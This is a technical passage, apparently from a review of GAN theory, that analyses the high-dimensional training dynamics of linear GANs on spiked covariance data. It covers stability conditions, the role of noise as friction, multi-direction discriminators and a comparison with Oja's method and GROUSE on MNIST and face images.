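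The gap cannot be the only cause, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, because both it and the discarded variance are zero in their counterexample. In both games, A has a zero eigenvalue at the solution, so A⁻¹ does not exist there. This is probably at least as important as the gap.

### Sharing the direction between the players

Zhu and colleagues repaired the game for r = 1 by making the two players share a direction v of length 1. The generated covariance is bvvᵀ and the discriminator's matrix is cvvᵀ, where the generator controls v and b and the discriminator controls only the number c. With the ordinary inverse replaced by one that ignores directions of zero variance, the objective becomes

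Tr K − c·vᵀKv + b − b/c.

This game's value is Tr K − λ₁ whichever player moves first, which closes the gap without changing the generator-first value. For K = diag(4, 1), the solution is v = (±1, 0), b = 4 and c = 1, with value 1. Zhu and colleagues proved that gradient training with infinitely small steps converges to the PCA solution unless v starts at right angles to the top principal direction.

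Sharing the direction removes most of the competition between the players. The update of v increases vᵀKv, the variance along v, just as one would to compute the first principal component without a discriminator. Feizi and colleagues proposed a similar fix for larger r. An outer step chooses the subspace by maximising the variance inside it, and the two players compete only within that subspace. Both fixes reach the right subspace by building PCA into the game.

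## An exactly solvable model of GAN training

Most of the convergence proofs for linear GANs described so far assume exact averages over the data and infinitely small steps. Real training uses a few noisy samples at a time and steps of a fixed size. Wang, Hu and Lu (2018, *A Solvable High-Dimensional Model of GAN*) analysed a linear GAN that trains on one real sample per step. They derived equations that predict how training proceeds when the data have many dimensions, and used them to determine when training finds every feature in the data, when it misses some and when it circles.

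### Data with a few strong directions

From here on, n is the dimension of the data and d is the number of features to learn. Each real sample is

y = Uc + √η a.

The d columns of U are the features, which are unknown orthonormal vectors. The vector c holds a random signal for each feature, with mean zero and variances Λ₁, …, Λ_d. Λ is the diagonal matrix of these variances. The vector a is standard Gaussian noise in all n dimensions, so η is the noise variance in each direction.

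Statisticians call this the spiked covariance model. The covariance matrix UΛUᵀ + ηI has eigenvalue Λ_ℓ + η along feature ℓ and η in every direction orthogonal to the features. The spikes are the few eigenvalues above the flat background η, and PCA is used to find their directions.

In the main example of Wang and colleagues, n is 5,000 and the two features have variances 5 and 3. With η = 2, the eigenvalues are 7 and 5 along the features and 2 in the other 4,998 directions. The features contribute 8 to the total variance and the noise contributes 10,000. If the number of samples grows only in proportion to n, no method, including PCA, can recover U perfectly.

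### The game and its updates

The generator has the same form as the data, ỹ = Vc̃ + √η ã, and trains only the matrix V, whose columns also have length 1. In the example it already has the correct signal variances and noise level, so only the directions remain to be learned. (A later section covers generators that assume the wrong signal strengths.) The discriminator is a single direction w of length 1, and its score for a sample is (y·w)². The game is

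min over V of max over w of E[(y·w)² − (ỹ·w)²].

The discriminator is trained to find a direction in which real samples vary more than generated ones, and the generator is trained to increase the variance of its samples in that direction. Noise adds η to both averages, so it cancels, and the objective and its solutions are the same at every noise level. When V = U, the objective is 0 for every w. Noise can affect training only through the randomness of individual samples.

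One training step has two parts:

1. Draw a real sample y and a generated sample ỹ. Add (τ/n)[(y·w)y − (ỹ·w)ỹ] to w and rescale w to length 1.
2. Draw a fresh generated sample ỹ with signal c̃. Add (τ̃/n)(ỹ·w)c̃_ℓ w to each column ℓ of V, and rescale the columns to length 1.

Here τ and τ̃ are the learning rates of the discriminator and the generator. Training uses each real sample only once, and n steps count as one unit of time.

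### Why a few overlaps are enough

To judge a run, it is enough to know the angles between the three sets of directions. Their inner products, or overlaps, are

P = UᵀV,  q = Uᵀw,  r = Vᵀw,  S = VᵀV.

P measures how well the generator's directions match the true ones, q how well the discriminator's direction matches the true ones, and r how well the generator's directions match the discriminator's. S holds the overlaps among the generator's directions. Because all the directions have length 1, each overlap is the cosine of the angle between two of them. With two features, nine overlaps can change, compared with 15,000 weights in V and w.

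Wang and colleagues proved that these overlaps follow a deterministic differential equation as n grows. For any fixed time T, the expected difference between the overlaps and the equation's solution is at most C(T)/√n throughout the first nT steps.

The 1/√n comes from how random changes add up. Each step changes each overlap by an average amount plus a random amount with mean zero, both of order 1/n. Over n steps, the average parts add up to a change of order 1. The random parts partly cancel, so they add up to only order √n · 1/n = 1/√n, which is about 0.014 for n = 5,000.

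Individual weights stay random however large n is, even though the angles become predictable. A typical entry of w has size 1/√n, so we rescale it by √n. Noise in a single sample changes the rescaled weight by an amount of order 1/√n, and n such changes add up to order √n · 1/√n = 1. Wang and colleagues describe the weights by a stochastic differential equation, which includes a random term. In a test with one feature and n = 10,000, the predicted distribution of the weights agreed closely with a simulation at four times.

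The theorem assumes an objective with bounded derivatives, which excludes the example's quadratic objective. *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments* (Bond and Doğan, 2026) restates the theorem for the quadratic objective with rescaled weights, where the overlaps cannot exceed 1, and sketches a proof. That version gives the discriminator as many directions as the generator, so it covers this model only when there is one feature.

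The other limitation concerns long runs, because C(T) grows exponentially with T in the proof. Wang and colleagues argue that the growth stops once the weights have a fixed length, since the overlaps are then bounded. However, this shows only that the error stays below some constant, not that it shrinks with n. For example, all the overlaps are close to zero at a random start. If they were exactly zero, the solution of the equation would stay there forever. In a real run they start at about 1/√n and can grow, but the time this takes increases with the logarithm of n.

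*High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2022) studies such starts for stochastic gradient descent on a single loss. Near the uninformative point, the overlap multiplied by √n is still random, and the signal-to-noise ratio determines whether it drifts back towards zero or away from it. Predicting when a GAN run leaves this region therefore requires its actual initial overlaps.

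### The equations

When the generator's statistics match those of the data, the equations are

dP/dt = τ̃(q rᵀΛ + PL)

dq/dt = τ(Λq − PΛr + κq)

dr/dt = τ(PᵀΛq − SΛr + κr) + τ̃(Λr + Lr)

dS/dt = τ̃(r rᵀΛ + Λr rᵀ + SL + LS),

where L = −diag(r rᵀΛ), which keeps only the diagonal entries, and

κ = (1 − τη/2) rᵀΛr − (1 + τη/2) qᵀΛq − τη².

Each term corresponds to part of an update:

- Λq comes from real samples, which turn w towards any feature it already overlaps with. The pull is strongest for features with large variance.
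- −PΛr comes from generated samples, which turn w away from directions that the generator already produces.
- q rᵀΛ is the generator's response. Its columns turn towards w, which brings them closer to the true features only to the extent that w overlaps with those features.
- The equation for r combines three effects. Real samples turn the discriminator towards the true features, which brings it closer to the generator to the extent that the generator already overlaps with them (PᵀΛq). Generated samples turn the discriminator away from the generator (−SΛr), and the generator follows the discriminator (τ̃Λr).
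- The equation for S tracks the angles between the generator's columns, which can come closer together when several of them turn towards the same w.
- The terms with L and κ come from rescaling the columns of V and the vector w to length 1.

The opposite signs of −PΛr and PᵀΛq make rotation possible, as opposite signs do in the game xy.

### How sampling noise becomes friction

The noise level appears only in κ. Its most important contribution there is −τη², which makes the discriminator's overlaps shrink at rate τ²η².

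The rate follows from the length of w. Each step adds random noise to w in all n directions. When q and r are small, the noise from real and generated samples together adds 2τ²η² to the squared length of w per unit of time. Rescaling w to length 1 then shrinks every component at half that rate, including the useful ones the discriminator has learned. With τ = 0.2 and η = 2, the overlaps shrink at a rate of 0.16.

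This friction is absent from the continuous-time analyses in earlier sections, where the dimension stays fixed and the step size shrinks to zero. With ten times as many steps, each a tenth the size, the systematic movement of w is the same, but noise adds only a tenth as much to its squared length. In the limit the noise has no effect, and even individual weights follow a deterministic path. In this model, the step size τ/n also shrinks as n grows, but each sample adds noise in n directions, so the effect of noise per unit of time stays the same.

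Ben Arous and colleagues found the same distinction for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Below a critical step size, quantities such as overlaps follow gradient descent on the expected loss. At the critical size, a correction term appears that can change which fixed points are stable. In *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks*, Rangriz (2025) found a similar correction for networks learning a single direction. Above a critical value of the step-size constant, these networks' weights grow without limit, which rescaling prevents in the GAN model.

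### Four stages of a successful run

Wang and colleagues simulated the example with τ = 0.2, τ̃ = 0.04 and η = 2. The run went through four stages, which the equations predicted closely:

1. The discriminator finds the feature with variance 5, and q₁ rises quickly.
2. The generator copies this feature. P₁₁ rises, and q₁ falls because real and generated samples now vary by similar amounts in that direction.
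3. Once q₁ is close to zero, the discriminator turns to the feature with variance 3, and q₂ rises.
4. The generator copies the second feature, and q₂ falls to zero.

At the end, P is close to the identity matrix and the discriminator has no overlap with either feature. The order follows from the term Λq, which makes the stronger feature grow faster. Because w has length 1, it cannot align fully with both features, so it turns to the weaker one only after the generator has reduced the difference along the stronger one.

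A discriminator with one direction can therefore teach the generator several features, one after another. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be why discriminators can be much simpler than generators in practice. (The next section discusses discriminators with several directions, which can learn features simultaneously.)

### The condition for success

If q and r are both zero, every variable in the equations stays constant, whatever the value of P. Every alignment of the generator is then a fixed point, including complete failure (P = 0) and perfect recovery (P = I). For training to succeed, complete failure should be an unstable fixed point and perfect recovery a stable one.

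Take one feature with variance Λ and let p be the generator's overlap with it. If the generator's columns are at right angles, small values of q and r for this feature change according to

dq/dt = τΛq − τpΛr − τ²η²q

dr/dt = τpΛq − (τ − τ̃)Λr − τ²η²r.

The last term in each line is the friction. It subtracts τ²η² from both eigenvalues of the Jacobian and leaves their imaginary parts unchanged.

At p = 0 the two equations separate, and q grows at rate τΛ − τ²η². The discriminator can learn the feature only if this rate is positive, which requires τη² < Λ.

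At p = 1 the eigenvalues without friction are

Λ[τ̃/2 ± √(τ̃²/4 − ττ̃)].

For a generator learning rate below 4τ, these eigenvalues are complex and have real part τ̃Λ/2, so without noise, nearby runs would spiral away from perfect recovery. Stability requires τ²η² to exceed τ̃Λ/2, or equivalently τη² to exceed (τ̃/τ)Λ/2.

Both requirements must hold for every feature, which gives the condition of Wang and colleagues:

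(τ̃/τ) · Λ_max/2 ≤ τη² < Λ_min.

When the two sides of the left inequality are equal, the real part is zero, and we cannot determine stability from this calculation. In the example, τη² must lie between 0.5 and 3, so η must lie between about 1.58 and 3.87.

| η | τη² | Growth rate of q₁ at failure | Growth rate of q₂ at failure | Largest real part at recovery | Simulated run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
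| 1 | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.06 | Oscillates |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.44 | −0.06 | Learns both features |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.36 | −0.04 | −0.54 | Learns only the first |

At η = 1 the discriminator learns both features easily, but the friction is too weak to stop the rotation. At η = 4 the rotation dies out quickly, but the discriminator loses the second feature faster than it can learn it. Wang and colleagues call this mode collapse. The missing "mode" here is a direction of variation in the data, whereas the modes in the earlier StackedMNIST experiments were separate clusters.

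A suitable noise level exists only if τ̃/τ is below 2Λ_min/Λ_max, which is 1.2 in the example. If the variances were 100 and 1, the generator's learning rate would have to be less than a fiftieth of the discriminator's.

The condition also goes against the usual advice to lower the learning rate when training is unstable. In the successful run, dividing both learning rates by ten would reduce τη² to 0.08 but leave the lower limit at 0.5, so recovery would become unstable.

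### Why the generator stops short of perfect alignment

At η = 2, perfect recovery is stable, but so are many nearby alignments. The resting point for one feature becomes stable as soon as p reaches a critical value p*, at which the product of the two eigenvalues is zero:

p*² = (Λ − τη²)(Λ + τη² − (τ̃/τ)Λ)/Λ².

For the feature with variance 5, p*² is 4.2 × 4.8/25 = 0.806, so p* is about 0.90. For the feature with variance 3, p*² is 2.2 × 3.2/9 = 0.782, so p* is about 0.88. The generator's directions differ from the true ones by about 26° and 28°.

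Wang and colleagues solved the equations numerically and found that runs starting near zero overlap end at these critical values. Below p*, real and generated samples differ enough for the discriminator to detect, and the generator keeps improving. At p*, friction cancels the discriminator's remaining growth, so its overlap fades. The generator then has no signal to learn from, and more samples do not help.

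Within the stable range, more noise only lowers the final alignment. The formula for p* reaches its maximum of 1 − τ̃/(2τ) where τη² equals (τ̃/τ)Λ/2, the lower limit for that feature. With τ̃/τ = 0.2, the alignment at p* therefore cannot exceed 0.90. At η = 4, the formula gives only 0.72 for the first feature, the one the generator still learns. The final alignment approaches 1 only if both τ and the ratio τ̃/τ become small. Wang and colleagues point out that this agrees with theories that assume a much faster discriminator, such as that of Heusel and colleagues.

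### Other places where a run can end

For a single feature with matching statistics and η = 1, Wang and colleagues listed every kind of resting point.

| P | q | r | Situation | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither player has found the feature | Stable if noise is too strong and the generator is not too fast |
| 0 | 0 | Not 0 | The players agree on a direction unrelated to the data | Possible only if τ̃ is at least 2τ |
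| Not 0 | 0 | 0 | The generator has the feature and the discriminator has lost it | Stable close to P = ±1 if the generator is slow enough |
| 0 | Not 0 | 0 | Only the discriminator has the feature | Never stable |
| Not 0 | Not 0 | Not 0 | Both players overlap with the feature | Calculated numerically |

In the fourth row, a discriminator that has found the feature cannot keep the generator from learning it, unlike the nearly perfect discriminators of Arjovsky and Bottou. With a quadratic score, a slight overlap between the discriminator and generator is enough for the generator to start following the discriminator.

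With the discriminator's learning rate fixed at 0.3, a generator rate of 0.03 led to the successful state in the third row. At 0.2 and 0.4, training settled into two different kinds of cycle. At 0.47 it converged again, but to the state in the fifth row, where all three overlaps are nonzero. A fast generator therefore doesn't always cause oscillation, although the state it reaches can be worse than the successful one.

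Which stable point a run reaches depends on where it starts. At η = 4 in the two-feature example, the state with only the first feature and full recovery are both stable, and at full recovery the largest real part of the eigenvalues is −0.54. A generator that started close to both features would keep them, whereas one that starts near zero loses the second.

Wang and colleagues also note that their condition is sufficient but not necessary for recovery to be stable and failure to be unstable. In their simulations where the condition did not hold, training always went to some other bad state, such as one with a missing feature. They did not prove that every run succeeds when the condition holds. Bond and Doğan likewise describe the stability conditions as local, with no guarantee about which starting points lead to recovery.

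### Does noise stabilise GANs?

Wang and colleagues concluded that a suitable amount of background noise prevents oscillation, and described their work as the first theoretical explanation of this effect in terms of training dynamics. For this model, the local part of the claim follows from the eigenvalues, because noise subtracts τ²η² from their real parts and enough of it makes perfect recovery stable. The evidence that a run with too little noise settles into a lasting cycle comes from numerical solutions and simulations.

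At η = 1, reducing the generator's learning rate from 0.04 to 0.01 also stops the oscillation. The formula for p* then predicts alignments of about 0.97 for both features, better than the 0.90 and 0.88 of the noisier run, but the slower generator needs more samples to reach them.

The effect also depends on how many samples go into each update. Wang and colleagues say their analysis extends to small batches. In this model, averaging the discriminator's update over two pairs of samples makes the gradient more accurate but halves the friction. At η = 2, the friction falls from 0.16 to 0.08, below the 0.1 needed for the stronger feature, and recovery becomes unstable.

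When the noise levels of the data and the generator differ, stability depends on the average of the two η² values, so a practitioner could leave the data unchanged and add noise only to the generated samples. If the data have η = 1, the generator's noise variance must be above 2 for training to be stable.

The result applies to deep GANs only by analogy. Wang and colleagues cite the practice of injecting noise when training multi-layer GANs, but that noise can work differently. In the Dirac-GAN, instance noise stabilises training by changing the average objective, and it has no such effect when the objective is a plain difference of average scores. The model here has exactly that kind of objective, and its friction comes from random updates combined with a fixed length for w. Success with one kind of noise is therefore weak evidence for the other. Bond and Doğan regard the mechanisms found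 in this kind of model as hypotheses to test in deeper networks, and the claim about noise seems best treated the same way. One test would be to vary the batch size and the discriminator's learning rate while keeping the average objective fixed, and to check whether oscillation starts where the friction becomes too weak.

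## Learning a surrogate subspace with several features at once

In Wang and colleagues' model, the discriminator has a single direction, so the generator learns its features one after another. In *Exploring the Precise Dynamics of Single-Layer GAN Models*, Bond and Doğan (2024) gave the discriminator as many directions as the generator. They describe the game as a way to learn a "surrogate" subspace that represents the unknown true one, and compare it with older subspace-learning algorithms.

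### Three subspaces and a distance

The true subspace is the span of the features U. It exists by assumption in the spiked model, but for a set of photographs nobody knows what it is or whether it exists. The surrogate subspace is the span of the generator's columns V, which change during training. The reference subspace is the span of the top PCA directions of the data set, which Bond and Doğan compute separately to score the result. One of their captions also calls this subspace a surrogate, but it is not used to train the GAN. A GAN that matched the reference would have done as well as PCA, so this score can't show that a GAN does better than PCA.

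The score is the Grassmann distance, which uses the principal angles between two subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest among directions at right angles to the pair already chosen, and so on up to θ_d. The distance is

d_Gr = √(θ₁² + … + θ_d²).

It is 0 if the subspaces coincide and at most (π/2)√d, which is about 6.28 for 16 features. Given an orthonormal basis for each subspace, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of the matrix of inner products between the two bases. (The 2024 paper says that the singular values are the angles themselves, which is a slip.)

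A small distance means that the GAN has learned the subspace, but not necessarily a particular basis of it or the distribution of the data. Suppose the data have variance 5 along the first axis and 3 along the second. A generator with those signal variances whose columns point along the two diagonals has the right subspace and a distance of 0. But its samples have variance 4 along both axes, and their two coordinates are correlated, so its distribution is wrong. If both columns instead had variance 4 and the distribution were Gaussian, rotating the columns within the plane would not change the distribution, so training would not favor any one basis.

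With a quadratic discriminator, a generator can match the data's covariance without matching its distribution. Covariance fit and distance from the reference subspace can also rank generators differently. In an MNIST experiment in Bond and Doğan's 2026 paper, the generator with the best covariance fit was the farthest from the reference subspace.

### One discriminator direction per feature

The discriminator is now a matrix W with d orthonormal columns, and the score of a sample y is ‖Wᵀy‖², the squared length of its projection onto their span. The updates are

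W ← orth[W + (τ/n)(y yᵀW − ỹ ỹᵀW)]

V ← norm[V + (τ̃/n) W Wᵀỹ c̃ᵀ],

where orth makes the columns orthonormal, norm rescales each column to length 1, and the generator's step uses a fresh sample. The overlaps q and r become d × d matrices, Q = UᵀW and R = VᵀW. Their diagonal entries pair each feature or generator column with its own discriminator direction, and the off-diagonal entries pair it with the others.

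If all the overlap matrices start diagonal, they stay diagonal, and each feature behaves like a separate GAN with one feature, so the features no longer compete for a single direction. In the earlier example, the variances are 5 and 3, τ = 0.2 and η = 2. With a single discriminator direction, while that direction is aligned with the stronger feature and the generator has yet to learn that feature, the direction's overlap with the weaker feature shrinks at rate τ(5 − 3) = 0.4. If the weaker feature has its own discriminator direction, their overlap grows at rate 0.44 from the start.

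The additional directions don't widen the range of noise levels that permits learning. The 2026 paper shows that, near a resting point where Q and R are zero, each discriminator direction follows the same linear equations as when there was only one.

Bond and Doğan argue that a powerful discriminator can therefore speed up training, contrary to the usual practice of keeping it weaker than the generator. Their argument applies to a discriminator that has more directions but still uses a quadratic score. It doesn't cover the nearly perfect classifiers whose gradients vanish.

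### The simulations

Bond and Doğan solved the equations for two features with τ = 0.2, τ̃ = 0.04 and noise levels η of 1, 2, 3 and 4, starting the diagonal entries of P and Q at 0.1. Simulated training followed the predicted curves. At η = 5 or above, the generator learned nothing.

The paper gives the signal covariance as diag(√3, √5), but the reported failure doesn't fit those values, so the variances used below are 3 and 5. A feature is learnable only if its variance exceeds τη². At η = 4 this limit is 3.2, so features with variances √3 ≈ 1.73 and √5 ≈ 2.24 would both already have failed. With variances 3 and 5, the stronger feature fails exactly at η = 5, where the limit reaches 5. Wang and colleagues also used 5 and 3 in the simulation that this one extends. The square roots are probably standard deviations, since related work on subspace estimation writes the signal covariance as Λ².

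### Does a strong feature help a weak one?

A second set of solutions started with off-diagonal overlaps as well. Bond and Doğan set each initial overlap to 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 and compared their discriminator with the one-direction version at η = 2. Their discriminator learned faster and reached higher final overlaps in all four cases, and its advantage was larger when the initial overlaps were closer to zero. The weaker feature ended with almost the same alignment as the stronger one. They attribute this to interaction between features, which they say doesn't occur when a GAN learns one feature at a time.

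This explanation has a problem, because the printed equation for Q puts H, the matrix that keeps W orthonormal, on the wrong side. It has HQ, whereas the 2026 paper has QH. QH must be right, because Q = UᵀW and orthonormalising W multiplies it by H on the right. The order doesn't matter for diagonal matrices, so the first set of simulations is unaffected. With off-diagonal entries, however, HQ adds the discriminator's overlap with the strong feature to its overlap with the weak one. Orthonormalising W can't do that, because it only recombines W's existing directions.

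Suppose every entry of Q and R is initially ε, so both discriminator directions have the same overlaps. The score depends only on the plane that W spans, so we can replace the two directions by their sum and their difference, each rescaled to length 1. The sum has overlaps of √2·ε and the difference has none. Under the corrected equations, a direction with no overlaps never gains any. The sum therefore behaves exactly like the one-direction model with initial overlaps 41% larger, which puts it less than one unit of time ahead.

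If the starting overlaps were all equal, as the paper's description suggests, the corrected equations therefore can't produce the large gains in the plots. The misplaced factor most likely caused those gains. The plots show only solutions of the equations, with no simulated training to check them against. Features can still influence each other through generator columns that mix them, but this also happens with a one-direction discriminator. At these settings, the one-direction model already predicts final overlaps of 0.90 and 0.88, so the gap between the features was already small.

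Having several directions still helps in real training, because random weights give each direction different overlaps, so the second direction has something to amplify. Smaller initial overlaps mainly slow learning. At the growth rates above, each tenfold reduction delays the discriminator by about 2.7 units of time for the stronger feature and 5.2 for the weaker.

### When the number of features is unknown

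So far the generator has had as many columns as the data have features. Bond and Doğan extend the analysis to d true features, q discriminator directions and p generator columns, with d ≤ q ≤ p and p much smaller than n. The overlap matrices are then no longer square. To make them square again, Bond and Doğan add orthonormal columns to U and W until each has p columns, which they call uplifting. The true features remain the first d columns of the enlarged U. If the overlaps are diagonal, the added columns don't affect the original ones. Bond and Doğan say that otherwise the added columns contribute only minor noise, but they don't prove this.

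Uplifting makes it possible to analyse a generator that is too wide (p > d), but it doesn't reveal d. The discriminator can't improve its objective by pointing in a direction where the generator produces too much variance, so once the generator covers the true features, training doesn't remove its spare columns. Its surrogate subspace can then contain the true subspace along with p − d meaningless directions, and someone without access to U has to find out which directions are meaningless.

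### Oja's method and GROUSE

Ordinary PCA needs the n × n covariance matrix, which has 25 million entries for n = 5,000. Streaming algorithms avoid storing it by updating an estimate X, with d orthonormal columns, after each sample. Oja's method, from 1982, uses

X ← orth[X + (τ/n) y yᵀX].

This turns the estimated subspace towards each new sample. GROUSE, short for Grassmannian Rank-One Update Subspace Estimation, makes the turn explicitly. It splits the sample into its projection p = XXᵀy and the remainder r = y − p, and then applies

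X ← X + [(cos θ − 1) p/‖p‖ + sin θ r/‖r‖] wᵀ/‖w‖,

with w = Xᵀy and θ = (τ/n)‖r‖‖p‖. The direction p turns towards r by the angle θ, and every direction in the subspace at right angles to p stays where it was. The columns remain orthonormal without a separate step. (In these two algorithms p and r are vectors, not the overlaps of the GAN model.)

In two dimensions, suppose X points along the first axis, the sample is (2, 1) and τ/n is 0.1. The sample is 26.6° from the axis, and Oja's method turns X towards it by 8.1°, while GROUSE turns X by 11.5°. In high dimensions each turn is small and the difference disappears. In *Subspace Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, Wang, Eldar and Lu (2018) proved that the principal angles of both methods follow the same deterministic equations as n grows, even when many entries of each sample are missing.

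Oja's update is also the first half of the GAN discriminator's update, which then subtracts the same expression for a generated sample. Removing the generated samples from the GAN equations therefore gives the equations for Oja's method. For a feature with variance Λ, the overlap settles at

q² = (Λ − τη²/2) / (Λ(1 + τη/2)).

The table compares this with the critical alignment p* from the one-direction model, where a GAN generator that starts near zero stops improving. All values use τ = 0.2 and a generator rate of 0.04.

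| η | Oja, variance 5 | Oja, variance 3 | GAN, variance 5 | GAN, variance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | Oscillates | Oscillates |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.72 | Not learned |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.33 | Not learned | Not learned |

Oja's method works over a wider range of noise levels than the GAN, because the GAN's discriminator receives noise from generated samples as well as real ones. When the GAN does learn a feature, it ends slightly closer to the true feature than Oja's method does. The GAN's generator moves slowly and averages out some of the discriminator's fluctuations, while Oja's estimate changes with every sample.

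A smaller step has the same averaging effect on Oja's method. With τ = 0.04, the method would reach about 0.97 for both features at η = 2, but it would learn more slowly. So a GAN that beats Oja's method at one learning rate isn't necessarily the better algorithm. Bond and Doğan also write that the GAN outperforms Oja's method more consistently at higher noise levels, over a wide range of learning rates, but they report no figures. At equal learning rates, the equations predict the opposite for the weaker feature.

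### A third family of algorithms?

*Streaming PCA and Subspace Tracking* (Balzano, Chi and Lu, 2018) divides streaming algorithms into algebraic methods, which update an estimate of the top eigenvectors of a covariance matrix, and geometric methods, which take steps to reduce a loss, though it adds that many algorithms fit both descriptions. Bond and Doğan propose a third family, generative methods. They say that the other algorithms have the goal built in because they minimise the reconstruction error E‖y − XXᵀy‖², whereas a GAN is given only data and trained to produce more of it.

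But the GAN's objective also contains reconstruction errors. For orthonormal W, Pythagoras gives

‖Wᵀy‖² = ‖y‖² − ‖y − WWᵀy‖².

The average squared length of generated samples is fixed, because the columns of V have length 1. Up to a constant, the objective is therefore half the reconstruction error of generated samples minus half that of real samples. The discriminator is trained to find a subspace that reconstructs real samples well and generated ones badly, and the generator is trained to make its samples easier to reconstruct in that subspace.

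When the noise levels are equal and the discriminator plays its best response, the objective is half the sum of the positive eigenvalues of UΛUᵀ − VΛ̃Vᵀ, where Λ̃ holds the generator's signal variances. If the total signal variances are also equal, the objective is zero exactly when the two covariance matrices match. Like PCA, the game depends only on the data's second moments.

The GAN has more information about the task than Oja's method, which needs only the number of features. The GAN's generator is also given a signal variance for each column and a noise level.

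Balzano and colleagues explain that reconstruction error determines the basis of the subspace only up to a rotation. With the extra information of correct and distinct signal variances, the GAN's ideal solution fixes each column of V up to its sign. One can get the same basis from Oja's output by computing a d × d covariance matrix within the learned subspace and finding its eigenvectors, which takes little computation when d is small. The GAN reaches its answer generatively, but in this model it solves the same second-moment problem as the older algorithms.

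### Handwritten digits

For MNIST, Bond and Doğan flattened each image into 784 numbers and used the same learning rates as in the simulations. Since the true signal and noise are unknown, they chose the generator's signal and noise by testing, and used a variance of 5 for every feature and η = 1.

With 16 features, the Grassmann distance to the PCA reference was 2.46 after one pass through the data. The one-direction discriminator reached 3.17 after five passes and did not improve further in up to 20 passes. A random 16-dimensional subspace would score about 5.8, so both had learned a good deal. If all 16 angles between the learned and reference subspaces were equal, they would be 35° at a distance of 2.46 and 45° at 3.17. But a generator that found 12 directions perfectly and missed the other four would also score close to 3.17, so the distance alone can't distinguish the two cases.

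The gap also appeared with 36 features: the multi-direction GAN had learned recognisable images for all 36 after one pass, while the one-direction version still had noise in the last 18 after five. This is fairly strong evidence that learning several directions at once uses the data more efficiently, although the distances are single values with no spread over repeated runs. The saving in computation is less clear, since each step must also orthonormalise W.

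The distance oscillated around its final level, as the equations predict for the two-feature example at η = 1. This match is weak evidence at best, because the digits' variances differ from those in the example.

### Faces, and the claim of better features

On the Olivetti set of 400 face photographs, Bond and Doğan trained all three methods for 500 passes with 16 features. Oja's method approached the reference fastest at first, but the multi-direction GAN ended closer to it. The one-direction GAN was much slower and never came near the other two.

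The order agrees with the calculation for η = 2, where Oja's method learns faster and settles slightly farther away. The agreement is only qualitative, since the theory assumes training uses each sample once. A learning rate that falls over time might remove the GAN's final advantage, but the paper reports no test of this.

*Exploring the Precise Dynamics of Single-Layer GAN Models* concludes that GANs learn a more informative basis because they have to generate new data. Its evidence is pictures of the learned features. On both data sets, the GAN's features looked more varied or more like real images than those from Oja's method. Bond and Doğan did not measure the difference, for instance by asking people to rate the features or by using the features to classify images.

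The feature extraction on MNIST also favours the GAN. The features are the left singular vectors of each learned matrix. For the GAN, these are the principal directions of the signal in its own samples, if the singular values differ. Oja's matrix has orthonormal columns, so all its singular values are 1 and any rotation of its basis is an equally valid set of left singular vectors. Even an excellent subspace could therefore appear as unrecognisable mixtures of features. Finding the principal directions of the data within Oja's subspace first would have made the comparison fair.

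Oja's learning rate may also have been too high. The paper writes the update without dividing by n, as it does for the GAN. If the code did the same, the rate of 0.1 used on MNIST would let a single digit dominate the estimate. One of Oja's features did look like an 8, which Bond and Doğan attribute to the order of the images.

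## When the generator assumes the wrong signal strengths

In these linear models the generator learns only directions. Each column of V carries a random signal, whose variance the modeler must choose before training. Because the columns keep length 1, training cannot correct a bad choice. The quadratic GAN of Feizi and colleagues avoided this problem because its columns could grow and shrink. In their simulations, Wang and colleagues and Bond and Doğan (2024) gave the generator the true variances. For photographs the true variances are unknown, so Bond and Doğan chose them by trial and error. In 2026, they worked out what happens when the generator's variances are wrong.

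### What a quadratic discriminator can detect

The matrix Λ = E[ccᵀ] contains the second moments of a signal vector c, which are the average products of pairs of its entries. If the signals have mean zero, Λ is their covariance matrix. The discriminator's score ‖Wᵀy‖² is a weighted sum of products of two entries of y, so its average over real samples depends only on E[yyᵀ] = UΛUᵀ + ηI. The same holds for generated samples, with Λ̃ = E[c̃c̃ᵀ] in place of Λ.

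A single signal with second moment 4 could be Gaussian with variance 4, an even mixture of two classes with variance 1 and means √3 and −√3, or an even mixture of two classes with mean zero and variances 1 and 7. A histogram would show the difference, but a quadratic score has the same average on all three.

Equal averages don't guarantee equal training, because each update uses one sample, and single samples from these distributions look different. Bond and Doğan address this with a theorem whose proof they sketch. Higher moments affect only the random part of each step, which averages out as n grows, and the limiting equations for the overlaps contain only Λ and Λ̃. The data may therefore come from several classes, each with its own variances, correlations and mean. If class ℓ makes up a share π_ℓ of the data and has covariance C_ℓ and mean m_ℓ, then

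Λ = Σ π_ℓ (C_ℓ + m_ℓ m_ℓᵀ).

Simulations tested this on three signal distributions with Λ = diag(1, 3): a two-class mixture with mean zero, a four-class mixture with nonzero means and opposing correlations, and a plain Gaussian. At n = 1,500, the average alignment curves over five runs differed by at most 0.0039 on a scale from 0 to 1. The band of random variation (three standard deviations) was 0.035, so the simulations could not distinguish the three distributions.

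This kind of GAN therefore can't recover class means, class covariances or class sizes from the data. A discriminator with a different score could recover them, but Bond and Doğan leave open whether its training would still reduce to a few equations. For a discriminator with one direction, Wang and colleagues' general theorem already gives such a reduction if the score is smooth enough. Its equations use the same overlaps but average over the whole distribution of the signals.

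### Stability across a set of resting points

When the discriminator's overlaps are zero (Q = R = 0), every alignment of the generator is a resting point, as in the one-direction model. These points form a continuous set, or manifold, that runs from complete failure (P = 0) to perfect recovery (P = I).

Neural networks have such sets too, because many weight settings compute the same function. For this reason, Mescheder and colleagues proved convergence to a set of equivalent solutions rather than to a single point. Most points in the set here are incorrect, however, while every point in theirs is a correct solution.

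A small change to P or S that leaves Q and R at zero leads to another resting point, so the change neither fades nor grows. The Jacobian has zero eigenvalues in these directions. Bond and Doğan therefore examine stability only in directions that leave the set of resting points, by testing whether a small discriminator overlap fades or grows.

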